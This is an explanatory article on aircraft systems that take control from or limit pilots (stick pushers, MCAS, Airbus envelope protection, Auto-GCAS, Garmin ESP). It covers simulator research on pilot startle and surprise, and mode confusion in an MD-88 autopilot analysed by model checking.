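# When an aircraft takes control from its pilot in an emergency: automation surprise, trust and outcomes

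## How an aircraft can take control from its pilot

In an automatic takeover, a system starts moving an aircraft's flight controls by itself, without the pilot's input or against it. Some airliners, fighters and small private aeroplanes have systems that can do this, or that block part of what the pilot commands, when their sensors indicate danger. A pilot under stress may err, and so may a machine, so the problem common to all these systems is deciding which should act.

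Crashes have happened both when pilots overrode a correct automatic intervention and when the intervention itself was wrong. In April 2012 an ATR 72 airliner took off from Tyumen, Russia, with frozen deposits on its airframe, and its wings began to lose lift. The stick pusher, a device that pushes the controls forward in that situation, worked as intended. The crew had not recognised what was happening, overpowered the device and raised the nose, according to *Stick Pusher* (2025), an entry in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary. The crash killed or seriously injured everyone on board. In 2018 and 2019, 346 people died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes after MCAS, a function that automatically moved the stabilizer nose-down, acted on false sensor data.

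People who build and fly these aircraft have argued for decades over final authority, the power to decide which action the aircraft carries out when the pilot and the software command different ones. Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, reported an exchange between John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, and Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association. Lauber defended limits in the software because they let an ordinary pilot use the aircraft's full performance without a test pilot's skills. Rogers wanted an override button for emergencies the designers had not foreseen, because the pilot is responsible for the flight.

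### Pitch, bank and stall

Pitch is the movement of the nose up or down, and the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, controls it. Roll is the rotation that raises one wing and drops the other, and the ailerons, on the trailing edges of the wings, control it. Bank is the resulting angle between the wings and the horizon. Most jets can also tilt the whole horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to trim the aircraft so that it holds a given pitch without constant pressure on the controls. *Flight Controls*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes all of these. The FAA considers an aircraft to be in an upset when it unintentionally pitches more than 25 degrees nose-up or 10 degrees nose-down, or banks more than 45 degrees.

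Angle of attack is a different thing from pitch, and much of what follows depends on the difference. It is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An aircraft that is sinking fast can have its nose level with the horizon and still have a large angle of attack, because the air is coming at the wing from below. As the angle grows, so does lift, up to a critical value. Beyond that value the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, lift drops and the wing stalls. FAA's *Angle of Attack Awareness* stresses that this can happen at any airspeed and any power setting. (A stall in this sense has nothing to do with the engine.)

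To recover from a stall, a pilot must reduce the angle of attack, usually by pushing the nose down, which is hard to do close to the ground. When a stall warning went off on a Bombardier Dash 8 approaching Buffalo in February 2009, the captain's response was completely contrary to procedure and training, according to SKYbrary, and the aircraft crashed.

Protection systems also monitor load factor, which is the wings' lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. It is 1 g in level flight and higher in a tight turn or a sharp pull-up. The limits on speed, angle of attack, pitch, bank and load factor together define the flight envelope, the region in which the aircraft stays controllable and intact.

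An autopilot keeps the aircraft level or on a set course. It does not count as a takeover here, because the pilot switches it on, chooses what it does and can override it. Fly-by-wire replaces the physical link between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces with an electrical one. A computer receives the pilot's input and signals the machinery that moves the surfaces, so engineers can program it to limit or change a command. A takeover is also possible without fly-by-wire, using a motor attached to ordinary rods and cables. A stick pusher works in much this way.

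### From a warning to a landing

Interventions differ in how much they take from the pilot. The table lists them from least to most, with one system for each.

| What the system does | Example | What sets it off | Can the pilot cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | Terrain Avoidance and Warning System (TAWS) | Descending too fast, closing on terrain too fast, or terrain ahead on the flight path | There is nothing to cancel; only the pilot moves the controls |
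| Instructs | Collision avoidance system TCAS | Another aircraft converging, with too little time or distance left | The pilot can decline to follow |
| Resists | Garmin Electronic Stability and Protection (ESP) | Pitch, bank or speed beyond set limits while the pilot flies by hand | Yes: by force, by holding a button, or by switching it off beforehand |
| Limits | Airbus flight envelope protection | A command or a gust that would take the aircraft past a limit | Not by moving the controls while the protection is working |
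| Acts briefly and returns control | Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) | A predicted path that meets the ground unless recovery starts now | Yes: with a switch on the control stick |
| Flies the whole remaining flight | Garmin Autoland | A button that anyone on board can press, or a pilot who has stopped responding | Yes: with the autopilot disconnect button |

A warning leaves the pilot in full control. TAWS compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain and gives a caution, then a red light and a spoken instruction to pull up if danger is imminent. SKYbrary's *Terrain Avoidance and Warning System (TAWS)* advises crews to follow the red warning without hesitation. But the pilot needs time to hear the warning, believe it and move the controls, so it has to come early, and early warnings are often unnecessary. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System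 Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that some fighter pilots learned to ignore the warnings, while others missed them because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. Engineers argue for more automation partly because a system that flies the recovery itself can wait until it is too late for a pilot to do so, and will therefore interrupt far less often.

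TCAS goes beyond warning the crew by selecting the manoeuvre. It issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold to avoid another aircraft, and leaves the flying to the crew. FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) confirms that the crew keeps its full authority. But under FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond takes over responsibility for safe separation.

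ESP is the first system on the scale that acts on the controls, using the autopilot's motors to push against the pilot's hand. Dave Hirschman tested it for *Avionics*, a column from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, by deliberately over-banking a small Cirrus. At 45 degrees the stick pushed back with roughly 10 pounds of force and reduced the bank to 30 degrees. When he banked to 60 degrees, the force roughly doubled. A pilot who pushes hard enough can still overpower the system, which switches itself off below 200 feet to avoid interfering with take-offs and landings.

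If the pilot does nothing, ESP takes more control. According to the Garmin manual in ManualsLib's *Electronic Stability & Protection (ESP)*, once the system has been pushing on the controls for more than ten seconds out of any twenty, it engages the autopilot and levels the aircraft. Hirschman looked for situations in which the pilot and the system would work against each other and found none. But this was a demonstration flight with ESP's designer in the back seat, and a relaxed pilot who expects the system to intervene is a poor guide to how a frightened one would react.

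Boeing's 777 works on a similar principle to ESP. Its soft limits resist or warn the pilot, who can still exceed them by deliberate force. Airbus mostly uses hard limits, which a pilot cannot exceed by moving the controls while the protection is working. *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm* (Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues, 2017) gives the limits for an Airbus with flaps and landing gear retracted: 67 degrees of bank, pitch between 15 degrees nose-down and 30 degrees nose-up, and load between −1 and 2.5 g. Angle of attack is also limited. Above a threshold, the position of the stick sets it directly, and pulling the stick all the way back gives the maximum. According to Airbus (2023), these protections keep working after any single failure, but some or all of them can be lost after certain multiple failures.

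The systems in the last two rows of the table take full control of the aircraft. Auto-GCAS rolls a fighter upright, pulls a 5 g climb and returns control to the pilot, as Shapiro describes in *Point of Recovery* for the US Air Force. According to a test engineer's account in NLR (2017), from the Dutch aerospace laboratory, the pilot can override it with a paddle switch at the base of the stick or a push of 19 pounds. Garmin Autoland picks an airport, flies there and lands.

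How much control a system takes does not determine how easily the pilot can take it back. Auto-GCAS takes nearly all control for a few seconds, but the pilot can stop it with one switch. An Airbus limit leaves the pilot flying, but Evans found no single switch on an Airbus that would remove it. Several other manufacturers had fitted such a switch to their own systems. On the Canadair regional jet, for instance, the captain could disconnect the stick pusher with a toggle beside the knee.

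### Taking control, refusing a command, handing control back

People often run together three situations that put quite different demands on a pilot.

Automation takes control when it moves the aircraft in a way that nobody commanded, as a stick pusher does. It limits a command when the aircraft does less than the pilot asks, as when an Airbus stops rolling at 67 degrees of bank with the stick still hard over. It returns control when it stops flying the aircraft, usually because a sensor has failed or the situation is beyond what it can handle. An alarm normally sounds when this happens, but the pilot gets no advance notice and has to start flying when the problem is already under way.

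Blocking a pilot's command and taking control can overlap. Near its maximum speed, an Airbus raises its nose by itself even if the pilot pushes the stick forward, and Lombaerts and colleagues note that the pilot cannot override this by hand.

People arguing about computers that overrule pilots regularly cite accidents in which the automation instead handed control back. Air France Flight 447 is the usual example. Over the Atlantic in June 2009, ice probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft also lost the protection that might have prevented a stall. No computer overruled the crew, who suddenly had to fly by hand, stalled the aircraft and did not recover. FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017) suggests a wider pattern. Aircraft with envelope protection have generally had fewer stall accidents, and those that do occur typically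 follow a failure of the protection.

Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020) warn in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* that an autopilot that disengages when it becomes ineffective may bring the pilot back "at the worst possible time". They use this to motivate their own designs and did not measure it, but Flight 447 fits the description. Such an accident is evidence about leaving pilots unprepared, but it offers little evidence about whether a machine should be able to overrule them. The subject here is mainly automation that takes control or refuses a command.

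### Surprise, startle and trust

A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to a given input. In normal law, the everyday mode of an Airbus, pulling the stick all the way back cannot take the wing past its maximum angle of attack. In alternate law, a fallback mode used after failures, the same pull can stall the aircraft. Mode confusion occurs when the pilot is wrong about which mode is active.

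Automation surprise occurs when automation does something the pilot did not expect, or fails to do what the pilot expected. Mode confusion is one cause. Startle is a fast, involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus, with a muscle reflex and a sudden rise in heart rate. The FAA distinguishes it from surprise, which is the recognition that events do not fit one's understanding of the situation. A loud bang can cause both, but a silent mode change can surprise a pilot without startling them.

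Trust is a pilot's willingness to rely on a system, and it is calibrated when that reliance matches how reliable the system is in the situation. Unwanted activations reduce trust. In a nuisance activation, the system works as designed but the pilot doesn't need it, as when a terrain warning sounds for a pilot who has the hill in sight and is already turning away. An erroneous activation happens when false data or a fault triggers the system and there is no danger. Engineers can often fix nuisance activations by adjusting a threshold. Erroneous activations require better sensors or cross-checks, and a way to stop the system in flight. For this reason, according to SKYbrary, designers of stick pushers must let the crew override them.

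Most of the systems in service are deterministic programs. In a given mode, the same inputs produce the same output, according to rules that engineers wrote and tested beforehand. Mohrmann (2026) argues in *Solving the brittleness problem* that rigid automation and crews trained to follow procedure work very well together in situations that somebody foresaw, but can fail badly in others. This could happen with the Airbus limits, because ice lowers the angle at which a wing stalls but the stored limit does not change. Lombaerts and colleagues therefore tested, in a simulator, a version that re-estimates the limits in flight.

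A program can also follow its rules correctly but fail to act because its data are wrong. In October 2012, the crew of an ATR 42 near Prague were testing the aircraft's stall protection in flight. Water had got into both angle-of-attack sensors during repainting, and the sensors stayed fixed in one position. The crew slowed below the speed at which they should have stopped the test, and the aircraft fully stalled before they regained control.

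## What startle, surprise and workload do to a pilot's response

When stall protection does not activate, as happened near Prague, the crew have to recognise the stall themselves and move the controls correctly. They face much the same task when a system starts moving the controls and nobody on the flight deck knows why. Pilots handle these situations less well than emergencies they expect. One argument for automatic takeover relies on this difference, so it matters how large the difference is and how much of it training can remove.

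Surprise seems to be much more common than startle. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of incidents that crews report voluntarily, gathered 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle between 1994 and 2013, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*. These figures are rough because pilots use the words loosely. Only 37% of the startle reports involved an intense stimulus such as a loud noise.

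### From the event to the control input

*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) presents a model of what happens in a pilot's mind between an event and a response. Its central idea is the frame, a learned structure of knowledge about a kind of situation. On a normal approach, the pilot uses an approach frame. It covers what usually happens next, which instruments to watch and what to do if the speed drops a little, so most of the work needs no deliberate thought.

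Suppose the aircraft now begins to stall. The pilot has to detect this from a shaking airframe, a falling speed or a warning, and may fail to, because people overlook faint cues that seem unlikely under their active frame. The pilot then appraises the cue, judging what it is and whether it is dangerous. This is quick and nearly automatic if the cue fits the frame. If the cue contradicts the frame strongly enough, the pilot is surprised and has to search for an explanation. They may decide that they misread an instrument and keep the frame, or add a detail to it. In the hardest case they have to drop the frame and find another, which is called reframing. Once the pilot has a frame that fits, the right action is often obvious. The pilot carries it out and watches how the aircraft responds, and the cycle starts again.

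Startle begins during the fast appraisal of a stimulus. Martin, Murray and Bates (2013), in *Pathological Reactions*, cite laboratory work in which the reflex began as little as 14 milliseconds after the stimulus, whereas thinking about something new takes more than 500. If the pilot then judges the threat to be real, growing stress draws attention to whatever looks threatening and fills working memory, the small store that holds a person's current thoughts. A pilot can also be startled without being surprised. For example, lightning in a forecast thunderstorm makes people jump, but they can carry on because they know what it is.

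Surprise slows a pilot down because the pilot has to search for an explanation. That search takes time and effort, is disrupted by stress more than the other steps are, and can lead to the wrong explanation. Landman (2019) applied the model to several flights in her doctoral thesis, *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit*. In 2005 the captain of West Caribbean Airways Flight 708 apparently mistook a stall for an engine failure, raised the nose, and disregarded the first officer, who twice called out that the aircraft was stalling. The crew do not seem to have been badly startled, since they asked air traffic control for a lower altitude and did not declare an emergency.

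A Boeing 737 crew near Brisbane in 2013 had a milder version of the same problem. They accidentally selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft climb unexpectedly, and they disconnected the autopilot. When the aircraft later began to bank left, they blamed the autopilot again and took 80 seconds to realise that it was off.

These flights illustrate the model but don't test it, because they were chosen for seeming to fit it. An experiment by Landman gives firmer support. Landman misled non-pilots about which way an aircraft was banked, in a simulator and in real flight, then asked them to level the wings using the instruments. Some rolled the wrong way too quickly for stress to have overwhelmed them, so the wrong expectation was enough to cause the error. The Tyumen crew may have made a similar mistake when they overpowered a stick pusher that was working correctly, since the push looks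 like a fault to a pilot who isn't thinking of a stall.

### Response times and errors in the simulator

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) put 18 Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the events came in the form they knew from training, but they did worse when the events were unannounced. According to Landman, pilots took longer to respond to surprising events both in this study and in one on autopilot failures in small aircraft, and some responded exceptionally late. Casner's pilots also had trouble recognising an unexpected wind shear, a sudden change of wind that can make an aircraft lose speed. The researchers did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

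Landman, Groen and colleagues designed the experiment in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017) to close that gap. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, took a refresher on stall recovery and practised on eight upsets in a moving simulator. Each then met the same stall twice. Before one, the researchers told the pilot that a stall would come at a landmark. Before the other, they pretended that the experiment had moved on to sensory illusions and asked the pilot to look at a sickness scale next to the throttles. At that moment, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator quietly trimmed the nose up. Half the pilots met the surprise stall first.

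The pilots made their first control input after 2.02 seconds on average when they expected the stall, and after 4.12 seconds when they did not. The standard deviations, which measure the spread between pilots, were 0.92 and 1.08 seconds, so a fairly slow pilot in the surprise condition took more than five seconds. The paper plots the control inputs of one pilot who did nothing for about six seconds. The effect size, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread, was 2.09. Researchers count anything above 0.8 as large.

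Some of that delay comes from looking away, as the paper acknowledges, and the experiment cannot separate that part from the time the pilots spent reframing. But several pilots called the distraction realistic. Delays of this size matter to regulators, who certify aircraft on assumptions about how quickly a pilot reacts.

The order and quality of the pilots' actions were also worse. The table shows how many pilots, out of 20, met each of four criteria drawn from the FAA's recovery procedure.

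| Step in the recovery | Stall expected | Stall unexpected | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the autothrottle, which sets engine power, before moving the controls | 11 | 6 | 0.69 |
| Start by pushing the nose down, without large roll or rudder inputs | 16 | 6 | 1.23 |
| Push promptly and ease off gently enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 | 0.61 |
| Use trim to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 | 0.85 |

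The effect of surprise varied widely among the pilots. Six met as many criteria in the surprise stall as in the expected one, five met three fewer, and none met more. All 20 recovered without approaching a critical safety limit. On average, they lost roughly 1,500 feet of altitude in the expected stall and 186 feet more in the surprise one.

Many pilots missed steps even in the stall they expected, so weak training could be part of the explanation. Landman and colleagues could not rule out that fully proficient pilots would resist surprise, but an earlier experiment by Jeffery Schroeder makes that less likely. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Schroeder trained 40 Boeing 747 pilots in stall recovery until they were proficient and then checked them. The researchers led the pilots to expect a different event and then stalled the aircraft on final approach. According to Landman, 78%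 made errors in a procedure they had already applied many times. But Schroeder had no comparison group that expected the stall, so surprise may not account for all of those errors.

Startle close to the ground produced a different kind of failure. In a study that Martin and colleagues describe, 18 pilots flew an approach in an airliner simulator. Pilots must abandon the landing and climb away if they cannot see the runway at a set height, called the decision altitude. The cloud reached 100 feet below that height, so all 18 should have climbed away. When they were 40 feet above the decision altitude, they heard a fire alarm and a loud explosion.

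Five pilots flew normally, six were slightly slow, and the remaining seven performed very poorly. Of those seven, some impulsively climbed away at once and others delayed for a long time. Three descended to less than 100 feet above the ground, and two continued to land from severely unstable approaches. The seven include hasty decisions as well as dangerous ones, since a pilot who climbs away too early is at least moving away from the ground. *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* (2016), by Martin and colleagues, reports that about one third of the pilots had considerable cognitive impairment. Earlier laboratory work suggests that such impairment can last up to 30 seconds after a severe startle, which is longer than the time left in that approach.

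### When the pilot also has to fly

Workload is a separate burden from startle and surprise, and a recent experiment allows a comparison. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios alone in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft. While flying, the pilots heard numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Slow clicks meant that flying or fright had left them little spare attention. After each scenario, the pilots rated their startle and surprise from 1 to 5.

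Clicks were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point of startle, or about a fifth of a second slower at the top of the scale than at the bottom. An engine failure, which the pilot had to counteract by hand, slowed clicks by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, even after the researchers allowed for startle and surprise. It also lowered the share of correct answers by about 25 percentage points. A lightning strike was highly startling but needed no action, and its effect soon faded. In these scenarios, therefore, hand-flying a damaged aircraft took up more of a pilot's attention than being startled did.

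Surprise had no significant effect of its own, which seems to contradict the stall experiment. The paper suggests that its events were too easy to explain, so the pilots had little reframing to do. The two experiments also measured different things. Clicking at numbers measures spare attention, while stall recovery requires the pilot to pick the right procedure from memory. A wrong frame can lead the pilot to pick the wrong procedure without slowing the clicks.

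Differences between individual pilots accounted for about 29% of the variation in clicking speed that startle, surprise and scenario did not explain. Pilots with more flying hours slowed down less, with a correlation of about −0.6, which is strong for a sample of 26. But more experienced pilots also tended to be older, and the study did not separate the effects of age and experience.

Whole crews also had trouble when several things went wrong in succession. *Startle Update* (Rosenkrans, 2015) describes a European experiment in which the autopilot stopped responding to heading commands, so the crew had to take over by hand. Birds then struck the engines. On a simulated Boeing 747, one engine failed and two more surged, meaning the airflow through them became unstable. Two thirds of the 747 crews ran the procedure for several failed or stalled engines, although their training called for the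 surge procedure. More than half returned to the same runway, although the weather there had been bad minutes before and they now had a tailwind. Every crew landed, but the researchers had expected them to find all this easy.

### What training changes, and when

European rules require airlines to cover startle and surprise in training, but there is little time for it. Landman puts an airline pilot's recurrent training at about 16 hours in the simulator and 8 hours of theory a year, half of which goes on tests and checks. Pilots also tell each other what the scenarios contain. Air France 447 accident investigators criticised such exercises as repetitive and well known to crews.

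*Startle Effect Management* (2018), commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes a study in which NLR and the airline KLM taught 40 volunteer KLM pilots a technique for recovering their composure. *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* (Masson, 2026) sets out the technique's steps, which are named after those for recovering an upset aircraft. "Unload" means breathing, relaxing the muscles and making contact with the other pilot. "Roll" means saying aloud what the pilot sees, hears and feels. "Power" means looking ahead and questioning assumptions.

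Pilots who used the technique collected information more effectively after an unexpected event. A classroom session followed by coaching in the simulator worked better than the classroom session alone, though the team thought pilots would need more repetition for the benefit to last. The same team designed and evaluated the technique. The main results are ratings of behaviour, which do not show whether pilots moved the controls correctly any sooner.

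Landman ran controlled trials that address that question more directly. In one, ten pilots practised handling uneven engine thrust in varied scenarios, in mixed order and with little warning. Ten others practised the same responses in a fixed order and were told beforehand what would happen. When both groups faced a new problem, the pilots with varied training were more likely to apply what they had learned, and more of them landed successfully.

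Another trial tested a checklist in which pilots relax, call out the basic flight readings, outline the problem and make a plan. The twelve pilots who learned it planned ahead better than the twelve who did not, but their immediate responses were worse, apparently because they tended to start the checklist too early. An airline's own method, in which pilots turn their head slowly from the side window across the instruments to their colleague, was less successful, as very few pilots used it when a surprising scenario came. Landman notes that the airline had explained and rehearsed it less thoroughly.

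A US study by Michael Gillen also found that targeted training helped. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that trained crews did equally well in a high-altitude and a low-altitude scenario. Success depended most on identifying the problem correctly at high altitude, while the crew's management of time was a significant predictor of success near the ground. Gillen aimed to help crews through the period of impairment without trying to eliminate startle.

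On real flights, pilots use these methods selectively. For *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* (2024), Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten pilots at an airline that had taught a "reset" since 2017. The pilot announces the reset, presses back into the seat, breathes slowly, tenses and relaxes the muscles, and checks on the other pilot. All ten liked it, and one crew noticed a warning light only after using it. The pilots valued checking on their colleague most and mostly skipped the muscle exercise.

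But several interviewees described an urge to act at once, and one said the reset felt like losing valuable time. The paper calls this the startle paradox: the more stressed a pilot is, the more they need the method and the harder it is to begin. The interviewees saw little use for the method after an automation surprise. Seven of the ten were instructors, so this is probably a favourable group.

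A larger survey had broadly similar results. *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events* (Ko, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 92 commercial, military and private pilots, 95% of whom had experienced startle or surprise in flight. The pilots rated breathing techniques as more effective than other methods, although only 23% had been trained in them. They named lack of time as the main barrier to using a similar method in a critical event. Pilots who described their training as more varied and unpredictable did not report significantly less stress. This seems to conflict with Landman's trial, but the trial measured performance, while the survey asked pilots to remember how they felt.

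Similarly, *Cabin crew startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, 2026), a survey of 348 cabin crew, found that those with training felt better prepared but recalled no less stress or lasting anxiety.

This training mainly helps crews once the aircraft is under control, when they gather information, plan and choose where to land. Automatic takeovers happen in the seconds before that. A pilot five seconds from hitting the ground has no time for a breathing exercise, and Landman's checklist made immediate responses worse. Varied practice is more promising for those seconds because it gives pilots better frames before the event, but the evidence for it comes from one trial with 20 pilots.

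### Comparing the pilot with an automatic response

These experiments compared surprised pilots with prepared ones, or trained pilots with untrained ones. None compared a pilot with an automatic system facing the same event, so they cannot establish that a machine should act in the pilot's place.

In the stall experiment, a computer could have started lowering the nose almost as soon as the angle of attack passed its limit, saving most of the four seconds that surprised pilots needed. At high altitude that would matter little, since every pilot recovered anyway. Close to the ground it might not be enough, because even the pilots who expected the stall lost about 1,500 feet. Protection would help most there by preventing the stall. The impairment is a reason for automation only where the danger leaves less time than a surprised pilot needs, and where the system can still do something useful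 in that time.

The system also has to identify the danger correctly. In one of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, a bird strike on the angle-of-attack sensor at 800 feet set off a continuous false stall warning. The pilots only had to keep flying and land. A stick pusher relying on that sensor alone would have pushed the nose towards the ground. In this case, a pilot who hesitated because the warning did not fit the other instruments would have been slow but correct.

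Accident records make pilots' responses to surprise look worse than they are, because they leave out crews who were surprised and recovered. Masson reports that surprise worsened the outcome in more than 70% of the accidents that the NLR and KLM team reviewed, but Landman and colleagues note that most surprises in everyday flying have no consequences.

Simulators may err in the other direction, because pilots know that something will happen and that it cannot kill them. Ethics committees would not let researchers persuade them otherwise. Real emergencies can produce reactions that are hard to provoke in a laboratory. One pilot told Martin and colleagues about a captain who froze during a steep descent towards the runway. The first officer tried several times to take control and even hit the captain, without success. The captain recovered and steered away only when they came out of the cloud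 heading for an apartment building. There would have been a strong case for an automatic system to take control at that point.

So the laboratory results probably understate the effect of fear. They may also overstate the difficulty pilots ordinarily face, because researchers compensate for the missing fear by adding distractions, combining failures and restricting the pilot's options, as Landman acknowledges. Many of the experiments also tested one pilot alone, whereas an airline pilot has a colleague who might notice a mistake. No one knows how far these biases cancel out.

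A takeover can itself startle the pilot. Landman lists sudden, uncommanded aircraft movement, along with loud noises, as a cause of startle. If the pilot doesn't know why the aircraft moved, the pilot is also surprised and has to find an explanation while the system is still intervening or has just handed back control. The impairment measured in these experiments is therefore also a risk of the takeover if the pilot can override the system or gets control back after a few seconds.

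## Why pilots misread what the automation is doing

Automation can surprise pilots even when it works as designed. Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) note in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* that this happened in many of the accidents to which automation contributed. The crews expected the automation to do something else. Mode confusion is a common cause of such mistakes.

Most of the research concerns autopilots, which pilots switch on themselves. In an automatic takeover, the pilot also has to work out what the system is doing and how it will respond to the next input. But airline pilots use an autopilot on nearly every flight, while they may experience a takeover only once in a career, or never, so they have far less chance to learn how a takeover system behaves.

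### How mode confusion arises

Pilots predict what automation will do from a mental model, a simplified idea of how it works. Rankin and colleagues think no pilot could conceivably understand every system of a modern airliner in full detail. The gaps in pilots' knowledge usually do no harm, because procedures and checklists cover them.

Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings did much of the early research on cases in which the pilot's mental model fails. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) summarises the pattern in Sarter and Woods's work: the automation acts without having just been given a command, the pilot's mental model has a gap, and there is weak feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next.

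The same input can have different effects in different modes. Turning the knob for climb rate usually changes only the rate. In one mode of the MD-88, an airliner from the 1980s, it also cancelled the altitude at which the climb would have stopped. A pilot who knows which mode is active can allow for this, but the mode may change by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a certain height. The only sign may be a few letters changing on a small panel. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, calls this kind of change an indirect transition and includes it in a list of about 15 design features that tend to cause mode errors.

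Some researchers therefore blamed the interface more than the amount of automation. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, attributed the trouble to inappropriate feedback and interaction. Woods and Sarter (2000), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, argued that the difficulties were more than separate glitches. They found the same patterns among doctors using computer systems in critical care.

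### An MD-88 that climbed through its altitude

In 1995, Everett Palmer of NASA described a well-known example of automation surprise from a study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby (2002) retells the case in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* and uses it to demonstrate a way of finding such problems by computer.

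The autopilot's pitch mode determines whether the aircraft climbs at a set vertical speed, climbs at a set airspeed, or holds its altitude. Altitude capture is a separate setting, and unless it is armed, a climbing aircraft continues past the altitude the pilot has dialled in instead of levelling off there.

Shortly before the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude, the autopilot switches to a special pitch mode, ALT CAP, to level off smoothly, and disarms the capture setting. From then on, only ALT CAP will stop the climb, so if the pilot selects another climbing mode, the autopilot will not level off at the chosen altitude.

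The crew in Palmer's case had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet. Air traffic control cleared them to 5,000 feet. The captain dialled in that altitude, which armed the autopilot to capture it, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to the airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot went into altitude capture mode (ALT CAP), and the window that lists armed modes went blank. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute.

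As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, still climbing fast, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while an altitude warning sounded. On a real flight it could have entered airspace assigned to another aircraft. The capture had in fact armed, but the captain had cancelled the level-off himself by turning the wheel.

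The table reduces the case to the steps that matter.

| Event | Pitch mode afterwards | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft stop at 5,000 feet? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft comes near 5,000 feet | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

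Rushby built the last column from two rules that a pilot might hold. The pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude, unless the pilot cancels it. These rules omit ALT CAP, but that causes no trouble as the aircraft nears 5,000 feet, because it will stop climbing there anyway. The pilot's expectation no longer matches what the autopilot will do once the pilot selects vertical speed. This returns the autopilot to its starting state, but the pilot still expects the climb to end.

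Nobody can read a display and react to it in a tenth of a second, so the captain must have been reaching for the wheel before the mode changed. He then had about 15 seconds to notice the blank window before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

### Finding the mismatch by computer

Rushby's method describes both the autopilot and the pilot's beliefs as state machines. A state machine lists the states something can be in and the events that move it between them. This example needs only three variables: which of four pitch modes is active, whether the capture is armed, and whether the pilot thinks the capture is still in force. Six events can change them. The pilot can select vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold, or press the capture button, and the aircraft can come near the chosen altitude or reach it.

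The pilot and the autopilot agree as long as this condition holds:

*pilot expects a stop* = (*capture is armed* or *pitch mode is ALT CAP*)

The equals sign means that both sides are true or both are false. A program called Murphi tries every event from the initial state and from each new state it reaches, checking the condition after every step. This exhaustive search is called model checking. If the condition fails, Murphi prints the sequence of events that led there. If it runs out of new states without a failure, no sequence of these events can break the condition. Murphi found the sequence in the table in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer.

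Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) explain the same result with diagrams in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*. The autopilot can be on course to stop in two states, with the capture armed or in ALT CAP, but in the pilot's mental model they are one state. If the pilot then selects vertical speed, the aircraft will still stop in one of these states but not in the other, and the pilot cannot tell which outcome to expect.

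A test pilot in a simulator behaves much more like an airline pilot than a three-variable description does, but can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. The search can cover all of them because the description omits so much, including the aircraft's speed and exact height. The description also allows some impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before coming near it. These can cause false alarms, but they cannot make the search miss a mismatch of this kind.

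The search proved most useful for checking repairs. Leveson and Palmer had already found the flaw by going through a description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft went into altitude hold, but warned that this could have side effects. Rushby ran the search on the repaired design and found that a pilot who pressed altitude hold partway through the climb would now disarm the capture without knowing it.

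Rushby changed the design so that altitude hold only suspended the capture, and the search found another mismatch. A pilot who pressed the capture button during the level-off would think the capture was cancelled, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during the level-off, and the search checked all seven reachable states without finding a mismatch. If sensible repairs can leave new surprises in a system this small, a designer working on a real autopilot has little hope of finding them all by inspection.

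He also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture could change at any time. This produced many mismatches, but none followed the pilot's own actions if a light showed whether the capture was armed and the pilot checked it before every input. Checking that often would be hard. The MD-88 already displayed whether the capture was armed, but the captain would have had to read the change within a tenth of a second.

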